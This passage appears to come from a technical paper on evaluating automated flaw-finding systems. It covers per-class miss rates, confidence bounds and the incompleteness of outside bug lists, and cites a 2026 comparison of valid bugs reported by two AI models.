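The overall miss rate can be much lower than the rate for some classes of flaw. If 200 of 265 flaws were memory errors, and the generators together missed three of those and 20 of the other 65, the overall rate would still be 8.7%, but the rate for flaws other than memory errors would be 31%. Reporting each class separately requires enough outside flaws in every class. If a class has only 30 and at least one generator finds each of them, the true share that all the generators miss could still be almost 10% at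 the usual 95% confidence level.

The outside list will also be incomplete. In *Active-SWE* (2026), experts found that only 9.6% of the valid bugs GPT-5.5 reported were already on record, compared with 48.0% of those Claude Opus 4.8 reported. Operators who counted only matches with the list would overlook most of GPT-5.5's valid finds. They should use the outside list to look for what the generators miss, and execution checks to confirm what the generators find.
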